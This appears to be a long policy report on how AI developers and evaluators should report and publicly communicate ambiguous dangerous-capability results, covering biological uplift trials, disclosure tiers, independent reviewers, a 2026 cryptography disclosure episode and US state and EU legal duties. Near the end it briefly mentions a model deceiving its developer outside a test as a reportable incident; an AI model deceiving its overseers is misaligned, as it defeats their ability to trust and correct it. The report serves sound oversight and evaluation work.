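According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft advises evaluators to analyse the uncertainty, share the details and data, and qualify their claims. It separates variation in a model's answers from variation due to the choice of questions. It also warns that the statistical analysis may leave out other influences, such as prompt format. Even a correctly calculated confidence interval can therefore be too narrow, so the report should state which sources of variation the interval includes.

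The Princeton researchers want evaluators to report how results vary when a model repeats the same task. Suppose two models each score 70%. One always solves the same 70 of 100 tasks, while the other has a 70% chance of solving any task on each attempt. The second is less reliable for ordinary users, which is the researchers' main concern. It may also be more useful to an attacker who can recognise a correct answer, because three independent attempts would give it a 97% chance of solving any given task. A report that gives only the average would make the two models look equally dangerous.

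*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a July 2026 document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is aimed at outside evaluators who run existing tests. The network has ten members, including the UK, the US and the EU. The document explicitly leaves out uplift studies and the interpretation of results, so it gives no guidance on what to conclude if a score falls between two bounds. It is still useful for reporting departures from a plan. Under its guidance, evaluators who adjust prompts or scoring during testing should record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results.

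Canada's industry department, ISED, gives more guidance on interpretation in *What information should AI evaluators share?* The paper proposes confidence intervals for almost all evaluations. ISED also wants evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, say how far people checked any automated grading, and explain whether models' scores are bunched near the top of the scale. Its list of minimum contents does not include a statement of which results would have changed the conclusion.

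These documents help evaluators describe uncertainty but offer little guidance on how to act on it. In August 2026, NTI (2026) described a working group, convened with Concordia AI, that is seeking best practices for using biological evaluation findings in decisions about safeguards and release. The group distinguishes tests of an underlying model, a configured system, a set of safeguards, and the effect of AI on people's performance, and notes that none of them directly measures biological risk. Reports can already label each result by the type of test that produced it.

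### What to publish and what to withhold

Some details that would help readers judge a test could also help an attacker. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are AI developers, proposes sorting these details into three tiers.

| Tier | Who sees it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | Research question, general methods, participants' backgrounds, main findings, limitations |
| 2 | Trusted networks, such as government agencies, selected researchers and other developers | Full threat models, detailed methods and interpretation, elicitation techniques |
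| 3 | Only those responsible for safeguarding the model | Specific weaknesses, specialised training data, private test sets |

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* would keep from the public much of what STREAM calls for, including detailed elicitation methods and the reasoning that connects results to risk. Readers need these details most when a result is ambiguous. Both proposals would still make some essentials public: a sample question with any hazardous parts removed, human scores and the study's limitations.

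Many of the Forum's experts wanted public disclosure of elicitation efforts, but the group did not reach a consensus. The Forum therefore suggests that developers might publish the number of hours spent on elicitation or the general approach. Readers would learn how hard the evaluators tried, but little about whether they used the right methods.

The tier for some details also depends on the result. Some experts want more openness when a developer claims that a model lacks an ability, because outsiders need to check the claim and the details are less dangerous to publish. If a model has crossed a threshold, a developer may publish little beyond the overall risk level. An ambiguous result fits neither case, so a developer could cite it publicly as reassurance yet withhold the details on the grounds that the model might be dangerous.

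A developer can decide before the test what it will publish after each possible result. Otherwise, its omissions could reveal the result, for example if it usually names the model it tested and suddenly stops. A developer that uses an ambiguous result to justify weaker safeguards should disclose more about the test, since the public bears the risk if the interpretation is wrong. A developer that keeps strong safeguards in place has a better case for withholding methods.

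Much of the information that reveals ambiguity is not hazardous. ISED lists three main things to consider withholding: dangerous datasets, insights from adversarial testing, and questions that could leak into training data. The list does not include the number of participants, the confidence interval, the refusal rate, or whether a reviewer dissented. Some secrecy can also be temporary. The Forum suggests that a developer could share a weakness more widely after fixing it, or after a set period such as 12 months.

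### What outside reviewers can check

STREAM lets a developer withhold sensitive details without losing credit if an independent party, such as a government institute, receives them and confirms the relevant point in the model report. A reviewer who has seen the details can check whether the private questions match their public description, whether the evaluators set the thresholds before the test, and whether the elicitation was competent. A reviewer who also has access to the model can rerun the test.

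Reviewers can use questions that developers have never seen. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI developed with the NIST centre. Scale keeps the data private so that models can't learn the test. SecureBio holds back part of its evaluations for the same reason, and checks whether models do worse on the hidden tasks.

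A reviewer also has to be independent. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard covers access, conflicts of interest, control of the analysis, transparency and sensitive information. SecureBio, which helped write the standard, says it applies these rules by disclosing any funding from developers and refusing payment that depends on the results. Developers see its public report in advance and can identify confidential business information, but cannot remove a finding because it is unfavourable. If SecureBio redacts anything, it says whether the redactions materially affect its conclusions, so readers of an ambiguous result can tell whether the missing text might have settled the question.

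SecureBio applied this approach in its report on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. SecureBio tested two pre-release versions from 2 to 9 April 2026, with the biological content filters off. The model beat all the expert scores on knowledge tests, while its results on longer practical tasks were strong but "less conclusive". Readers can use the dates to judge how much the testers could have learned in a week.

As SecureBio describes it, AEF-1 protects the evaluator's control over interpretation but does not say how to interpret a borderline score. Independent reviewers can still conclude too much from weak evidence, and they cannot check tests that the developer ran but never mentioned. Their statement should therefore list what they saw and specify whether they are confirming a single fact, such as the date of a threshold, or endorsing the developer's conclusion.

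A company that controls the evidence can choose the parts that suit it, even though McCaslin and colleagues accept that developers are often best placed to interpret their own results. They point to the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years, and to Volkswagen's manipulation of emissions tests. These cases show that commercial pressure can lead companies to hide or distort evidence, but they are not evidence that AI developers have done the same. The paper also raises two more relevant concerns, that some developers report results only for models with safeguards on, and that some safety teams had only hours or days to consider results before a release.

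Companies can have less control over disclosure without everything becoming public. STREAM and AEF-1 take part of the decision about what to disclose away from the company that benefits from a favourable report. SecureBio also publishes its own reports alongside the developer's, so that the developer can't quote its findings out of context, and publicly corrects its own errors. This is much better than relying on the developer's summary, but access before release still depends on the developer's cooperation. As noted earlier, no third-party assessment of chemical and biological risks was disclosed for Claude Mythos 5.1.

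### A model entry for an inconclusive result

The entry below fills in the inconclusive case from the earlier worked example, an invented trial of written plans by 40 novices.

| Item | What the report could say |
|---|---|
| Claim | "We tested whether the model improves novices' plans by less than 15 points, the smallest gain that would matter." |
| Threshold | "We add safeguards if a model gives novices meaningful help with a known biological threat. Before the trial, we registered that an interval entirely below 15 points would rule this out, and one entirely above 30 would rule it in." |
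| Result | "The gain was 19 points (95% interval 11 to 27), with 20 people per group and the model's safeguards off." |
| Deviations from plan | "We planned to have two graders for every plan. One fell ill, so nine plans had only one grader. This happened before we compared the groups. Without those nine plans, the gain is 17 points (8 to 26)." |
| Competing readings | "Three of five reviewers think the model gave novices knowledge they lacked. Two think it mainly made the plans look more complete, which our rubric rewards." |
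| Conclusion | "The result is inconclusive. We are applying the stronger safeguards as a precaution." |
| Likelihood | "We think it is likely (about 60%) that the model gives novices meaningful help." |
| Confidence | "Our confidence is low because we have one trial and disagree about what its rubric measures." |
| Information withheld | "We have not published the plans or the full rubric. An outside reviewer has read both and confirms that the omissions do not affect our conclusion." |
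| What would settle it | "We will repeat the trial with 80 people per group and test whether novices can carry out harmless versions of the steps. We will report both results by 1 June 2027 and keep the safeguards until then." |

The last row includes two studies because a larger trial alone might not be enough. With 80 people per group, the margin of error would shrink from about 8 points to about 4. If the gain were still 19 points, the interval would run from 15 to 23, and the result would remain between the two bounds. The laboratory test could show whether the better plans help people do the work, which is what the reviewers disagree about.

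## Making public statements about uncertain results

Few people read model reports. Most learn about a result from a press statement or a headline, which has room for only one sentence, without the margin of error. The wording of that sentence largely determines what the public will believe.

### Five sentence forms

Developers and journalists usually describe capability results in one of five ways. The sentences can sound alike, but they need different evidence.

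| Sentence | Evidence it needs | How people mishear it |
|---|---|---|
| "The model can do this." | One well-documented success, with the tools, time and human help stated | It does this reliably, for anyone, in the public version |
| "The model helped people do this in a trial." | A comparison group, and an interval that excludes no effect | It would help anyone do the real, harmful task |
| "We found no evidence that the model does this." | A search that had a good chance of finding the effect | The model does not do this |
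| "We have evidence that the model does not do this." | An interval entirely below a margin fixed in advance, or a low score on a rule-out test after strong elicitation | No model does this, and none will |
| "We cannot rule out that the model does this." | A specific reason to suspect the ability, and an account of where the tests fell short | It probably does this; or, this is a lawyer's caution and means nothing |

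"We found no evidence" is the easiest of these statements to abuse, because someone who has barely looked can write it truthfully. Anthropic used it properly when it reported no evidence of uplift among the eight participants in its 2024 laboratory pilot, because it added that the pilot did not provide strong evidence either way. Assuming four people worked with Claude and four without, uplift on a pass-or-fail task would have been statistically significant only if everyone with Claude passed and everyone without it failed. The people with only the internet did well, so the pilot had almost no chance of finding uplift even if Claude was helpful.

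The phrase "we cannot rule out" has a similar weakness. It is true of any untested ability, so it is informative only if the developer also explains why it suspects the model has that ability.

Several of these sentences can be true of one study. The Active Site researchers, for example, found no clear evidence that AI helped novices finish the core tasks, had fairly good evidence against a fivefold gain, and could not rule out a doubling. A reader who sees only one of these statements will be reassured or worried depending on which one it is. Stating the size of the effect in the sentence prevents most of this confusion and usually adds fewer than ten words.

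### Announcing a precautionary classification

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 protections, safeguards against misuse and theft that it had not applied to any earlier model. Anthropic wrote in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it had not determined whether the model needed them, but "could not rule out the need". Its reasons were that Opus 4 clearly outperformed Claude Sonnet 3.7 on proxy tasks and that some outside testers reported its behavior was qualitatively different from that of any model they had tried. Anthropic also said that it was still evaluating the model and might return to the older protections.

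The announcement that Opus 4 had stronger protections was weak evidence about the model's test results. After releasing Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic had already decided to put such protections on its next most advanced model, even if it had not yet determined that they were necessary. It wanted to have them ready before it needed them and to start improving them early.

Anthropic's public announcement, *Activating ASL-3 protections*, used the wording "not yet determined", meaning that testing had not settled whether Opus 4 needed those protections. News reports simplified this in both directions. RTTNews' *Anthropic Implements Advanced Safety Controls For Powerful New AI Model* reported that Opus 4 "has not yet demonstrated a need" for such strict controls, which sounds as if the model had passed a test. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*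 relayed a TIME article as reporting that evaluators found the model "may be able to assist novices" in building bioweapons, which sounds like a failure. RTTNews also described ASL-3 as the company's highest tier, but Anthropic had a stricter one, ASL-4, and had concluded that Opus 4 did not need it.

Anthropic's wording changed slightly between May and September. The May statement concerned whether the safeguards were necessary. By September, Anthropic was describing what the model could do, writing that it could "no longer confidently rule out" the model's ability to help people with basic scientific training develop such weapons. The September wording is easier to understand, but readers are also more likely to mistake it for a finding that the model has this ability.

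In August 2025, OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High capability in biology and chemistry, while saying that it lacked definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Headlines and short news items will mention "High capability" and omit the caveat. "No definitive evidence" is also vaguer than "not determined", since it could mean that the evidence falls just short of proof or that there is hardly any.

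OpenAI changed its wording about GPT-6 Astra in 2026 as the evidence came in. In early August, it said it "cannot rule out" that the model had reached the Critical cyber threshold. By 1 September, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), it said that the model had reached the threshold and that only trusted testers would have its most powerful cyber capabilities at first. The biology rating kept its precautionary wording. Matching the wording to the evidence is good practice, but it only works if readers notice that "has reached" and "we are treating it as" are different claims.

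A developer can make the difference harder to miss by saying outright what it has not found, and what would make it change its mind. An announcement for an invented model could read:

"We are applying our stronger biological safeguards to this model. We have not found that it can help a novice make a weapon, but we can no longer show that it can't, because it beats experts on tests that our earlier models failed. We will publish the result of our next trial by 1 June 2027, and will relax the safeguards if the trial rules out a gain of 15 points or more."

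### What a chatbot transcript can prove

In April 2026, alarming chatbot transcripts made the news. A transcript is vivid and anyone can read it, so it reaches far more people than a benchmark score. If it is authentic, it proves that a model gave a particular answer to a particular prompt, and an expert may be able to confirm that the answer is correct. Both facts support a sentence of the first form, "the model can", but a careless reader or reporter can easily turn them into "the model helps people make weapons".

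Supporting that stronger claim would require knowing what the same person could have found with a search engine. It would also require knowing who was asking, because a novice might never have been able to have a conversation that alarms a virologist.

Publishing a model's worst conversation without the number of attempts leaves readers unable to tell how often the model fails. If a model gives a harmful answer to 1% of prompts and a tester tries 500 prompts, the chance of getting at least one harmful answer is more than 99%. A model that fails ten times as often would produce an equally alarming transcript in fewer attempts.

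Companies can overclaim in reply. A developer that dismisses a transcript because the information is already online is making a claim about uplift, and should support it by comparing the model's help with what people find unaided. If it replies that such answers are rare, it should rerun the prompts many times and publish the rate. It can say that its safeguards worked as intended only if it stated the intention beforehand. Anthropic stated beforehand that its ASL-3 protections were designed to stop long, repeated help with making a weapon, not to block single facts that are commonly available. A transcript containing one such fact would not show that those protections had failed, but a long conversation that led someone through several stages of the work would be much more serious.

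The version of the model that produced the answer also matters, because a transcript from the public product provides evidence about both the model's knowledge and its safeguards, while a transcript from a version with the safeguards removed provides evidence only about its knowledge.

### When a null result becomes a headline

Overclaiming safety is easier, because a writer only has to drop a few words. In 2023, researchers at RAND compared attack plans that people wrote with and without language models, and found no statistically significant difference. RAND announced the study under a headline saying that current AI does not meaningfully increase the risk of a biological weapons attack. The study did not establish this, because failing to detect a difference does not show that there is none.

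The researchers were more careful about the future and, as Anthropic notes, thought it prudent to keep watching as the technology changed. Anthropic's 2025 planning trials, which had a similar design, found much higher scores with Claude 4 models. This does not prove that the earlier headline was wrong about the models of 2023, but its word "current" was out of date within two years.

An accurate headline can be short. For the Active Site trial, "Lab trial finds no clear AI benefit but can't exclude a doubling" would have been accurate. Researchers rarely choose a newspaper's headline, but they do write the press release's title and first sentence, and they should assume that people will repeat these without the interval.

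### The cryptography statements of December 2026

Over the weekend of 28 and 29 November 2026, rumours spread that an American AI lab had cracked RSA-2048, an encryption standard widely used in banking. No lab had claimed this. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had predicted that labs were holding back discoveries of this kind, and thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* traces much of the early talk to people who mistook his prediction for a report. According to The Straits Times' *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge*, Elon Musk said he had heard about the break from a few people, and a workshop organiser at MIT fed the speculation by renaming a session on "the Anthropic results" to "Discussion".

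On Monday, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind two of the new "post-quantum" standards designed to resist quantum computers. The main result was a quantum method that beats earlier ones in theory, but only for keys much larger than anyone uses. Anthropic wrote that the work did not affect today's systems in practice but did lower its long-term confidence in one family of lattices. Many people concluded that the scare had been unfounded.

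They were also wrong. Two days later, US agencies disclosed that AI companies had made other discoveries, which did affect cryptography in current use. On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed in a joint statement that each had found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

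The official descriptions, and the press reports that tried to clarify them, leave different questions open.

The first statement was the *Joint Statement from ONCD, NSA, and CISA on Recent Advances*, issued by the US agencies that cover cyber policy, signals intelligence and civilian cybersecurity. It said the advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". Read strictly, this rules out only a threat that is both immediate and widespread. It leaves open a threat to a few important targets now, or to everybody in five years. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, went further the next day and said there was no immediate threat. Whitehouse also confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in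 use, but declined to name them or to say whether an attack would need a quantum computer.

The National Security Agency (NSA) had signed the joint statement that there was no immediate threat, but its separate advice seemed to contradict this. It called the discoveries, together with possible advances in quantum computing, a "significant threat", according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. It also urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum methods. Both messages can be right because they concern different secrets. Spies can copy encrypted traffic today and keep it until they can read it. If a government's secrets have to last 20 years and its networks take five years to upgrade, it needs the old encryption to hold for 25 years. A card payment needs it to hold for much less time. The agencies left most readers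 to work out for themselves why the two messages were compatible.

The press clarification about RSA-2048 was narrower than it sounded. The Financial Times reported on 3 December that the research had not broken the standard, according to Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026). The story relied on two unnamed people. "Did not break" leaves open whether the research weakened RSA-2048 or affected other algorithms. The omission of other algorithms mattered to Bitcoin owners because Bitcoin depends on elliptic curve cryptography, not RSA.

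Shukla and Lee report in *Crypto's crisis of faith deepens as AI threatens to crack Bitcoin's code* that Bitcoin fell below $51,000 that day, its lowest price in two years. The warnings probably contributed, but Bitcoin had already lost about a quarter of its value in November. The fall came two days before the companies' statement, so investors were reacting to the agencies' warnings and the earlier rumours. With little information available, people looked for clues in officials' behaviour. The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi reasoned that if the NSA saw an immediate danger to cryptocurrency, it would have managed the disclosure differently to avoid a financial crisis. His reasoning may be correct, but it is based on a press strategy and provides no evidence about the mathematics.

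*Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but thought businesses should still move quickly. The advice was sound. But in a case like this, "no evidence" means "no public evidence", because the people who have the evidence have said they are keeping it secret.

### Supporting a claim when the evidence is secret

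Outsiders had good reason not to accept the companies' claims on trust, even though the companies were justified in withholding their methods. Several things can partly make up for the missing evidence, some more convincingly than others.

The best confirmation probably comes from someone who has seen the evidence and gains nothing from the claim. Whitehouse's confirmation has some value because Britain is not selling shares. However, his agency had learned of the discovery from the US through classified channels, and Martin does not report how it concluded that the discovery was valid. The American and British statements should therefore not count as two independent pieces of evidence. The companies' separate discoveries are more independent, although the companies do not say in their statement whether they found the same weaknesses.

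Costly actions are also informative. OpenAI and Anthropic moved the upgrade of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027, and a company that was exaggerating would be less likely to pay for an earlier upgrade. But the British agency, which knows at least something about the discovery, kept its deadline for the highest-priority systems at the end of 2030. Outsiders cannot tell whether the agency and the companies disagree about the danger or only about how fast a large country can move.

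Sometimes a company can demonstrate a result while keeping the method secret. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) openly describes an attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and a faster attack on a reduced version of the AES cipher, and notes that neither affects systems in use. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), by the cryptographer Matthew Green, explains why the HAWK result was much easier to check. The HAWK attack runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the keys. Even if the code were secret, an outsider could generate a key pair, give the company the public key and ask for a forged signature. The AES result somewhat shortens an attack that still takes impractically long, so nobody can confirm it by running it. A computer-checked proof helps, but experts still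 have to confirm that the theorem matches the claim.

Google tried a more ambitious approach in March 2026, after its researchers found a way for a future quantum computer to break elliptic curve cryptography using fewer resources. They wanted others to be able to verify the result without getting what Google Research's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* calls "a roadmap for bad actors", so they published a zero-knowledge proof. Such a proof can convince someone that a statement is true without revealing why it is true.

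In *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026), the security company Trail of Bits describes using bugs in Google's proof software to forge a proof of an even better result, without having made any scientific discovery. According to Bischoff's *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results*, one forged proof was for an algorithm with none of the logical operations it would need to work. Google fixed the software, and its scientific claims held up, but for about two weeks outsiders had a proof that could also have been produced for a false claim. Bischoff adds that Google's algorithm did not stay secret for long.

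Even a perfect proof would have covered only the exact statement Google chose. The attack needs about 1,175 error-corrected qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, and the record in July 2026 was just under 100. The proof could not show when anyone would build a large enough machine, which is what most people wanted to know.

A company can also commit to a secret result by publishing a digital fingerprint of the file, as described earlier for test plans. If the text is short, however, a computer can recover it by fingerprinting a huge number of guesses until one matches. On 29 November, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Charles Hoskinson posted a fingerprint of the title of one of Anthropic's lattice papers, and by 7:10 the next morning somebody had recovered the title, according to thezvi. Adding a long string of random characters to the text before fingerprinting it prevents such guessing.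 A fingerprint shows that the file existed on a certain date, but not that its contents are correct.

Few of these methods carry over fully to biology. Nobody can safely demonstrate a weapon the way a cryptographer can forge a signature, and no formal proof can establish that a novice would succeed in a laboratory. Evaluators in biology depend mainly on outside reviewers who can read the withheld material, so who those reviewers are and what they are allowed to say matter a great deal. Developers who keep the methods behind a claim secret should also commit to a time when they will publish them or explain why not. OpenAI and Anthropic could have promised to do this once most systems had moved to the new standards, but their statement includes no such commitment.

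Anthropic handled the lattice papers better in this respect. Before releasing them, it shared drafts with outside cryptographers, who published their own assessment. The cryptographers asked AI labs to go further and report which systems they had tried to attack, which had resisted, and how much effort they had spent on each. Readers need the same information to interpret a null result in biology.

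### Google DeepMind's two accounts of its progress

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that AI had not significantly sped up the lab's AI progress. According to Decrypt's article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, the lab's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, even though AI wrote most of the lab's production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. In an interview published on 29 November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) was a major factor in recent gains.

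The two statements are compatible if the first is about the speed of progress and the second is about its causes. Suppose the index rises by 10 points every quarter. A year ago, the staff produced all 10. The remaining problems are harder, so the same staff would now produce only six, and AI contributes the other four. Progress has not sped up, but AI accounts for 40% of it. The News International headlined the interview *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, which introduces a third measure, the frequency of releases. A lab can release models more often without improving them faster if each release is a smaller improvement.

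The explanations are harder to reconcile. In October, Google DeepMind attributed Gemini 4 Argon's unusually high score to more computing power and organisational investment. If Kavukcuoglu meant the same model, the company has given two different accounts of one result. If the remark was about models released since then, the situation may have changed within weeks. A follow-up question would have settled which models Kavukcuoglu meant.

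The audience may also have influenced the emphasis. "No significant speed-up" reassures people who worry about a loss of control, while "self-improvement is a major factor" impresses customers and competitors. The statements may both have been sincere, but a company should give the measure, the comparison and the period each time it speaks on the subject. It could say, for example, "Our capability index rose no faster this year than last. We estimate that AI did a third of the work behind that rise, up from a tenth." With real figures in place of these invented ones, readers could tell whether the company had changed its mind.

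### Warning early or waiting

On 27 August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) quotes them as seeing "a limited window to strengthen cyber defenses". Their argument is about time, because hospitals and water companies need months or years to replace old systems, and delaying a warning until the evidence is conclusive may make it too late to be useful.

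An early warning can be worthwhile even when it will probably turn out to be wrong. Suppose a threat has a 5% chance of being real, and preparing for it would cost an organisation $1 million and prevent a $50 million loss if it is. Preparing would prevent an average of $2.5 million in losses, which is more than it costs, even though 19 out of 20 such warnings would be false alarms.

People who favour waiting reply that the calculation treats each warning separately. After several false alarms, organisations stop listening, so the next warning is worth less even if its evidence is better. The mathematician Elliot Glazer made a related complaint about the lattice papers, arguing that Anthropic and others had caused unnecessary panic by keeping a harmless result secret for weeks. thezvi answers that people will always complain about warnings until something goes badly wrong. That may be true,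 but it doesn't address Glazer's objection, which was to the secrecy. Anthropic issued no early warning in that case, and the rumours that spread instead were far more frightening than the papers.

A second objection is that the companies giving the warnings profit from them. In September, Axios described OpenAI and Anthropic as heading for potentially record-breaking share sales while trying to reassure both Wall Street and governments. Saying publicly that a model is dangerously good at hacking is one way to advertise it, and some of the companies that signed the August letter sell security products. Supporters of early warning can reply that such claims also hurt the companies by leading to delayed releases, restricted products and attention from regulators. The profit motive is a reason to seek confirmation from people who don't share it, though it isn't evidence that a claim is false.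 The August letter would have been more persuasive with such confirmation.

Critics also worry that a warning helps attackers, since a problem is more worth working on when it is known to have a solution. Google's experience suggests that a method may not stay secret for long once people know it exists. Hackers could also steal the attacks that the labs have discovered. The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to suspend their cryptography research, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). In their joint statement, the companies cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. This is a good argument for continuing the research but a weaker one for announcing it, since defenders can sometimes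 act on a private warning.

How much evidence a public warning needs should depend on what people should do in response. The cryptography warning called for an upgrade that organisations already needed because of quantum computers. A false alarm would mostly have led them to upgrade sooner, so fairly weak evidence was enough to justify the warning. A public warning that a chatbot might help someone make a virus is different, because it could be useful to a potential attacker but not to ordinary people. The government and the companies that sell synthetic DNA can act on such a warning, so a developer with an ambiguous result should tell them privately and early. It can then tell the public which safeguards it has added, and that it does not yet know whether they are necessary.

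## Legal duties when reporting risk and correcting the record

Since January 2026, California has required large AI developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments and prohibited them from misleading people about catastrophic risk. New York and Illinois will do the same from January 2027, and regulators in the European Union expect a much fuller account. These rules apply to ambiguous results, but lawmakers wrote almost nothing about how to describe them.

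### What three American states require

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The law covers only "frontier models", meaning those that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train (full text in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025). A model trained with less computing power is outside the law, however capable it is. The heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

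When a large developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. These summaries can go in its model report. The developer must also publish the framework that defines its capability thresholds. If it materially changes that framework, for example by moving a threshold in response to an ambiguous result, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

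The definition of catastrophic risk is fairly narrow. The model must contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. It could do so, for example, by giving expert-level help in making or releasing a biological weapon. The definition excludes risks from information that people could find in much the same form without an AI model, so a developer may need evidence about uplift to know whether a risk counts.

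Frontier developers of any size must not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers also must not mislead people about whether they follow their own frameworks. The law exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. A California State Assembly analysis lists this exception among the amendments that narrowed the bill, along with a cut to the original $10 million maximum penalty.

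The maximum fine is now $1 million per violation, and only large developers face it. That is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for any of them, so the fine alone is unlikely to change what they say.

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, use almost the same words for the prohibition and its exception. They differ mainly in timing, penalties and checking.

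| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor start on 1 January 2028 |
| Risk summaries at release | Yes | Yes | Yes, in a machine-readable format |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
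| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |

Illinois is the first state to require such audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The auditor can read unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the law, and checks compliance with a section that includes the ban on misleading statements. An auditor could compare a reassuring summary with the trial it describes. The law firm Akerman likens the law to securities regulation because it requires disclosure without letting the state decide which models are good or bad. An Illinois audit could show that a developer described an ambiguous result unfairly, but it could not establish whether the model is dangerous.

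### The EU's binding duties and its voluntary code

Article 55(1) of the EU's AI Act places four binding duties on providers of the most advanced models. As CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, summarises them, providers must evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, for example by demanding information or recalling a model. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

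The code of practice is voluntary. Regulators presume that a developer who follows it complies with the Act. A developer who has not signed it still has all four duties and must prove compliance another way.

The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) requires signatories to give the EU's AI Office a "Model Report" by the time they put a model on the market. The report must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and identify the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. It includes all evaluation results relevant to the risks, a description of the elicitation, and at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The voluntary reporting standards request similar information, but this report goes to a regulator. Signatories publish a summary only where it is necessary for assessing or reducing systemic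 risk, so the AI Office may see confidence intervals that are never made public.

Appendix 3 requires evaluations to have three qualities:

- Internal validity means that the results are as accurate as possible within the test. Evaluators can demonstrate it with large enough samples, measures of statistical power and repeated runs under different conditions.
- External validity means that the results are a usable guide to what the model does outside the test. Evaluators can support this by documenting how the test differs from real use.
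- Reproducibility means that other people can get consistent results from the same data, code and conditions.

The code offers these methods as examples, so a small trial does not automatically breach it. But a signatory would struggle to show internal validity if it called a risk acceptable because of a null result from a trial with 36% power.

Appendix 3 also treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, whereas Apollo Research had three days with GPT-6 Astra. If a signatory cannot find qualified outside evaluators, it must consider the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable, but the code does not specify how much weight to give that uncertainty.

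A signatory must update its Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its justification. Possible grounds include new tools for the model, a serious incident and better evaluation methods. SecureBio's retest of o3 and o1 in a harder format could be an example, since it found a nine-point gap between models that had appeared tied. A signatory must also update the reports for its most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when the model has not changed. If a deliberate change to the model prompts an update, the signatory must finish the update before releasing the change. The code allows a "reasonable amount of time" for other updates. The signatory must send each update to the AI Office within five business days of approving it.

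### Silence, precaution or reassurance

Suppose the developer in the earlier hypothetical trial has signed the code and wants to release its model in all three states and the EU in early 2027. The trial found a 19-point gain, which was inconclusive under the bounds the developer had registered. The developer can say nothing about the trial, announce stronger safeguards as a precaution, or reassure the public.

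A large developer has to summarise its assessments and their results at release, but none of the three state laws specifies how detailed the summary must be. A summary such as "We assessed biological risk and added safeguards" might be enough, although it omits the interval, the bounds and the reviewers' disagreement. If the trial ended a month after release, the developer would have no express duty to publish the result until it released another model or a substantially modified version. The result would not count as a "critical safety incident" either, since that requires actual harm or a model that deceives its developer outside a test. Under the EU code, by contrast, developers have to send the AI Office every relevant result.

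A reader of the LessWrong post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* objected that the ban on misleading statements discourages companies from talking about catastrophic risk. This worry is reasonable for interviews and blog posts, which are optional, but less convincing for release reports, which large developers must publish. The good-faith exception should also protect a careful statement of uncertainty.

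A precautionary announcement is legally the safest choice if it is accurate. "We cannot rule out that the model gives novices meaningful help, so we are adding safeguards" fits the evidence. The developer must then add the safeguards, or it would be misleading people about how it manages the risk. The state laws prohibit misleading statements that exaggerate catastrophic risk as well as those that understate it. "Our model enables novices to build weapons" would overstate the evidence and might be unlawful.

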